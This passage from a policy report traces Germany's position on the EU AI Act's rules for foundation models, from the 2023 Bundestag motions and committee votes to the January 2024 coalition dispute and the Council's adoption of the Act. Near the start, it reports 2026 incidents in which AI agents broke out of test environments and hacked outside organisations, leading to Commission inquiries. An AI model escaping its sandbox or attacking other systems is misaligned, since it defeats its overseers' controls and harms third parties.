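The duties for models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers until 2 August 2026. That year resembled the observation period in the joint paper, except that the legislators fixed its end in advance and did not make fines conditional on proof that self-regulation had failed.

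The size of the possible fines partly supports Germany's worry about small developers. Article 101 caps fines at 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the cap is €15 million for any company with sales of up to €500 million. That is more than fifteen times Aleph Alpha's 2023 sales, which were just under €1 million. A fine that large is unlikely for a company of that size, because fines must be proportionate and the Commission has to take a provider's commitments under the code into account. But Article 101, unlike the law's general rules on fines, sets no lower cap for start-ups.

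The Commission's first enforcement case, according to *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026), concerns two large American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026 their AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

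Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the law covers these incidents. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. In December 2023, Brantner welcomed the exclusion of research and development as "extremely important" to Germany. Barbara Benkstein of the AfD asked her how anyone could separate free research from supervised application when large technology companies do most AI research. Brantner replied that the distinction was not new and there was case law on it.

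The incidents of 2026 are borderline cases. The Commission can argue that the Act covers them because Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. That argument is stronger for models already on the market than for models that had never been released.

### Models before uses

The rules on models took effect on schedule, but the EU postponed the rules on high-risk uses. Most of these were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed fields such as hiring, education and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products.

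The bans on practices such as social scoring already apply. For most other risky uses, however, the rules on models take effect before the rules on applications, the reverse of what the three governments wanted when they argued for regulating applications rather than technology. A company that builds a tool that sorts job applications can already demand documentation from the developer of the underlying model, and the Commission can fine a developer that withholds it. The company's own duties to make the tool safe and fair for applicants begin sixteen months after the Commission gained the power to impose such fines.

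## The coalition parties, the Bundestag and Germany's yes vote

In November 2023 the coalition's ministries agreed on self-regulation for foundation models. In January 2024 the coalition had to decide whether to accept the compromise that negotiators had reached in December. The SPD and the Greens wanted to accept it, but the FDP resisted, and Germany's vote remained undecided until three days before the ambassadors met.

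### Agreement among the ministries

Self-regulation suited the FDP best. On 8 November, the day before Germany objected in the working party, the FDP's Maximilian Funke-Kaiser thanked the government in the Digital Committee for its position on foundation models, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023). He was addressing Anna Christmann of the Economy Ministry, a Green. He wanted "a reasonable legal framework" without overregulation, and he praised the G7's voluntary code as the more important step. Christmann mentioned a German statement on general-purpose models that she assumed the members already knew about, so the committee had some warning of what was coming in Brussels.

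The Greens in the Bundestag were less enthusiastic than the ministry their party ran. Tabea Rößner, who chaired the committee, called for a "balanced and more flexible solution" for foundation models. But she also endorsed the proposals of the Greens in the European Parliament, who wanted an approach like that of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That law puts its strictest duties on the largest platforms. A similar law for models would have had tiers, which the joint paper rejected ten days later.

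The SPD's Parsa Marvi wanted the AI Act itself to require developers to disclose their use of copyrighted training data, as the European Parliament had proposed. Rößner agreed with the Parliament on copyright too. In reply to a question from the AfD, Christmann said the government saw copyright as separate from the AI Act.

The November agreement was therefore mainly among ministries. Members of two governing parties had asked for more than it offered, but they did not attack it in committee afterwards. On 13 December Marvi only asked how the government judged the outcome in light of its initiative. At the same session Franziska Brantner, the Green state secretary in the Economy Ministry, thanked the FDP-led Justice Ministry. She told the committee that cooperation on this subject had been excellent, even though people always said the coalition only quarrelled.

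### Three motions from the opposition

Three opposition groups tried to commit the government to a position in the summer of 2023. Die Linke made the strictest proposal in its motion *Künstliche Intelligenz nachhaltig und sozial gerecht regulieren* (Sitte, Domscheit-Berg et al., 2023). The party wanted the law to treat all foundation models and general-purpose systems like high-risk systems, and wanted an authority to check high-risk systems before they reached the market. The plenary debated the motion on 6 July and referred it to the committees.

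The CDU/CSU wanted documentation duties only for "very large developers", defined by clear criteria in the law. In its motion of 4 July, *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (CDU/CSU-Fraktion, 2023), the group argued that companies that buy a model and have legal duties of their own need this documentation. Smaller developers would have to follow only the rules for AI outside the high-risk category. The group also wanted to delete the Parliament's copyright duties for foundation models, because it thought they belonged in the EU's copyright directive. According to the Bundestag, the group argued in a separate motion that Germany needed large models of its own, and criticised planned cuts of almost a quarter in federal AI funding.

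The CDU/CSU had thus proposed a form of tiered regulation three months before the trilogue took up the idea. Its plan was stricter than the joint paper for the largest developers, who would have had statutory duties from the start, and more lenient for small ones, who would not even have had to produce a model card. The group complained that disagreement among the ministries was weakening Germany in Brussels and demanded a single position "without delay". By November the government had agreed on one, but had rejected the distinction between large and small developers on which the CDU/CSU's plan rested.

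The AfD's motion was vaguer on this subject. Lenk, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) submitted the motion, *Umsetzung deutscher Positionen im Rahmen der Trilog-Verhandlungen zur Verabschiedung eines europäischen Gesetzes*, on the same day as the CDU/CSU's. The AfD wanted regulators to consider the specific application before imposing high-risk duties, and it warned against costs that small companies and start-ups could not bear. This principle was close to the government's, but the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023) lists no demand in the motion specifically about foundation models.

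The Bundestag took the CDU/CSU and AfD motions off its agenda for 7 July (Bundestag, *Abgesetzt*, 2023) and debated them for almost 70 minutes on 13 October. Ronja Kemmer of the CDU/CSU said that well-known AI companies had threatened to leave if the Act went too far, and that start-ups lacked the legal departments of the international technology companies. Petra Sitte of Die Linke saw loopholes for those same companies. She pointed out that ChatGPT had given false and misleading answers about the state elections in Hesse and Bavaria. Rößner called demands for deregulation "anachronistic".

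Speaking for the government in that debate, Brantner and Michael Theurer, an FDP state secretary in the Digital Ministry, both defended the risk-based approach. Theurer wanted a framework for AI systems in which the law could punish abuses. This was consistent with the joint paper, which accepted binding rules for systems and postponed sanctions only for models. After the debate the plenary referred both motions to the committees, with the Digital Committee in the lead.

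### The committee votes

On 8 November the Digital Committee recommended that the Bundestag reject Die Linke's motion. Every other group, from the SPD to the AfD, voted against the motion, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023). Foundation models were one of the main reasons. Funke-Kaiser thought that a blanket high-risk label would drive model development out of Europe. Kemmer objected that nobody could judge the risk without looking at the specific use, which was also the government's argument. Rößner thought that the motion contained several good points but that its demand on foundation models went too far.

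A week later the committee recommended rejecting the CDU/CSU's motion as well. The three governing parties and Die Linke voted against it, the CDU/CSU voted for it and the AfD abstained. The economic, research and EU affairs committees voted the same way that day. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023) on the motion shows that this time its opponents' reasons had little to do with foundation models. The SPD said the motion did not go far enough. The Greens said it lacked a position on biometric mass surveillance, the FDP wanted more on civil rights, and Die Linke opposed weaker rules for software that targets job advertisements.

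The coalition could therefore reject the motion without saying whether it wanted tiers, which helped because its members disagreed about them. The FDP's Maximilian Mordhorst supported the CDU/CSU group's warning that Europe must not fall behind in AI, but objected that the group had neglected citizens' rights.

### Influence without a vote

The AI Act is an EU regulation, which applies directly in every member state, so the Bundestag never had to approve it. The Bundestag's strongest instrument was a formal opinion under Article 23 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. The government must take such an opinion into account in EU negotiations. A statute cited in the AfD's motion also requires the government to base its negotiations on the opinion, unless it has important reasons of foreign or European policy to depart from it. Die Linke and the AfD both proposed such opinions. The CDU/CSU,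 whose plan was the closest to what the negotiators later discussed, submitted an ordinary motion, which could have put only political pressure on the government.

The governing parties had a majority and preferred to work informally. According to the Bundestag minutes, Armand Zorn of the SPD told the committee on 15 November that his group was trying to influence the trilogue through the government. Such influence is hard to trace. SPD and Green members may have helped persuade their ministers to accept the compromise in December, but the joint paper had not reflected their wishes on copyright and a graduated law.

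The committee also discussed the paper late. It met on 15 November, three days before the three governments circulated the paper, and discussed it on 13 December, five days after the negotiators in Brussels had reached a deal. Even then the government could not answer detailed questions. When Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU/CSU asked about a clause, Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the Justice Ministry replied that Jarzombek seemed to have more of the text than the ministries did.

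In 2024 the committee turned to how Germany would implement the law. Kilian (2024) advised it on this in May, before the Council adopted the Act, and warned that the timetable was tight. The Bundestag had nothing to decide until 2026, when it dealt with the German implementing law and adopted a resolution calling for effective and uniform market surveillance (Bundestag, 2026). By then it could not make the main decisions on foundation models, because the EU had set the duties and the Commission enforces them.

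### The verdicts of 13 December

The coalition parties' first reactions to the compromise showed no sign yet of a crisis. Rößner welcomed the deal because it created legal certainty. Her Green colleague Tobias Bacherle hoped for quick approval and thanked the ministries for averting "the odd blockade or threatened blockade" in the negotiations, although Germany had helped to bring the talks to a halt in November. Zorn was already asking which authority would supervise the Act in Germany.

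Jarzombek called the result the "worst of both worlds" because, in his view, the law allowed too much biometric identification and burdened foundation models with bureaucracy. He feared that developers might have to deposit their data, algorithms and model weights with the Commission. Brantner understood the clause to concern copyright, not the model's trade secrets. The final law does not generally require such a deposit, although the Commission can demand access to a model. Jarzombek's complaint about bureaucracy was consistent with his group's motion, because the compromise also put duties on the smaller developers whom the CDU/CSU had wanted to spare.

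The FDP's members of parliament said little against the rules for models. Mordhorst asked about loopholes for surveillance and thought the ban on emotion recognition could have gone further. Funke-Kaiser asked whether the EU could update the law without another trilogue, and Brantner assured him that it could. Both FDP members seemed more interested in improving the Act than in stopping it, and neither hinted in that session at their party's resistance in January.

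### Wissing's objections

Volker Wissing had been sceptical of the Act for most of the year. Since January 2023 he had publicly warned against a law that relied mainly on bans. The CDU/CSU acknowledged this in its motion but thought he had spoken up far too late. In the autumn he called for regulating applications instead of technology. According to the Bundestag minutes, he explained to the committee on 13 December that nobody could foresee how far a law covering the technology itself would reach. He also argued that AI was developing so fast that Europe's rules might soon be outdated, and that developers would then move elsewhere.

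Barbara Benkstein of the AfD quoted Wissing in the committee as saying, shortly before the final trilogue, that a failure of the AI Act would be "less dramatic" and that what mattered was getting it right. She asked whether the government thought it had got it right. Brantner said Wissing was "absolutely right" that negotiators should keep talking rather than accept a bad result, and then gave the compromise a broadly positive review. Meyer-Cabri added that Wissing had spoken for the whole government. The three ministries could all agree with his principle at that point because they had not yet had to apply it to a finished text.

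Wissing refused to judge the compromise before he had read it. He worried that people would accuse him of wanting to reject it, which he said was not his aim. He also said that the government had settled its position on the AI Act early, whereas in other areas it sometimes had to agree at very short notice. But the coalition only reached its agreement seven weeks later, three days before the vote.

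### The dispute of January 2024

The ministries could not agree on the text once they had it. In mid-January, France and Germany signalled that they wanted to revisit the rules for general-purpose AI because they feared for their national champions, Mangin reported in *Artificial intelligence*. Several other governments complained of inconsistencies that might cause legal uncertainty.

On 29 January, four days before the vote, Table.Media's *AI Act could fail in the Council* (2024) reported that the office of Chancellor Olaf Scholz (SPD) had intervened. The SPD and the Greens supported the compromise, while the FDP, and particularly Wissing's ministry, resisted it. Other governments were waiting to see what Germany would do.

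Wissing could probably have forced Germany to abstain by withholding his ministry's agreement, and an abstention would have had the effect of a no. But Marco Buschmann's Justice Ministry had helped lead the negotiations for Germany, and Meyer-Cabri had described much of the outcome as a success, especially the limits on biometric surveillance. If the FDP had prevented a German yes, it would have disowned the work of its own justice minister. It is less clear how far Buschmann himself shared the objections in January.

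On Tuesday 30 January Wissing dropped his opposition to the AI Act. "I campaigned until the very end for more innovation-friendly rules," he said in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Germany to Back EU AI Act as Digital Ministry Drops Opposition* (2024). He called the result a workable compromise that laid the foundations for trustworthy AI. According to Mangin, he also said he had obtained improvements for small and medium-sized companies.

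Neither Mangin nor Bloomberg names a provision that changed in return for his support. The main rules for models were the ones Brantner had described in December. Wissing also promised that Germany would use "the maximum scope" in implementing the law to avoid double regulation. This could help companies that use AI in areas where German authorities supervise them, but it would help developers of foundation models much less, because the Commission supervises those. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) concluded that Wissing had been unable to prevail, and on foundation models that judgement seems right.

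### The votes in Brussels

Wissing's retreat left France in a weak position. That Tuesday, observers in Berlin were still waiting for France to state its position. With Germany voting yes, France and Italy had three days to find at least two more states to help block the Act, and the group had to represent more than 35% of the EU's population. All 27 member states approved the Act in Coreper on Friday 2 February.

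Some governments may have joined the unanimous vote at that stage despite disliking the rules for models. A government that expects to lose has little reason to vote no, particularly when it will soon have to work with the Commission and the other states on applying the law. But the vote ended the attempt to replace statutory duties for models with self-regulation.

The two lead ministries celebrated the result together, and the Economy Ministry's statement on the vote quoted both ministers (BMWK 2024). Robert Habeck said that the EU had managed to balance AI's potential against its risks. Buschmann called it "a good day for innovation and for the fundamental rights in Europe" and thought the Act had found the right balance. Three days earlier, his party colleague Wissing had regretted that the rules were not friendlier to innovation. Buschmann could point to fundamental rights as well as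 business, which made it easier for him to defend the law as a liberal success. The Economy Ministry also claimed that the duties for models were limited "not least due to the advocacy of the Federal Government", but did not mention that the government had originally opposed making such duties binding.

The European Parliament approved the Act in March, and the Council formally adopted it on 21 May 2024. The Council's minutes (Council of the EU, 2024) list the Act as an "A item", which ministers approve without debate. The German AI Association (KI Bundesverband) said in *Annahme des AI Acts durch den Rat der Europäischen Union* (2024) that its members now largely knew which rules to expect, after negotiations whose outcome had at times been uncertain.

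Wissing remained critical of the law after it entered into force in August 2024. He told the German Press Agency that he "would have wished for a more innovation-friendly regulation" and that start-ups did not want to spend their money mainly on lawyers, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Wissing*. When the coalition collapsed that November, he left the FDP and stayed in office as a minister.

In 2025 his former party, the FDP, demanded an exemption for foundation models from the AI Act. A full exemption would go further than Germany's joint position with France and Italy, which would still have required every developer to produce a model card.
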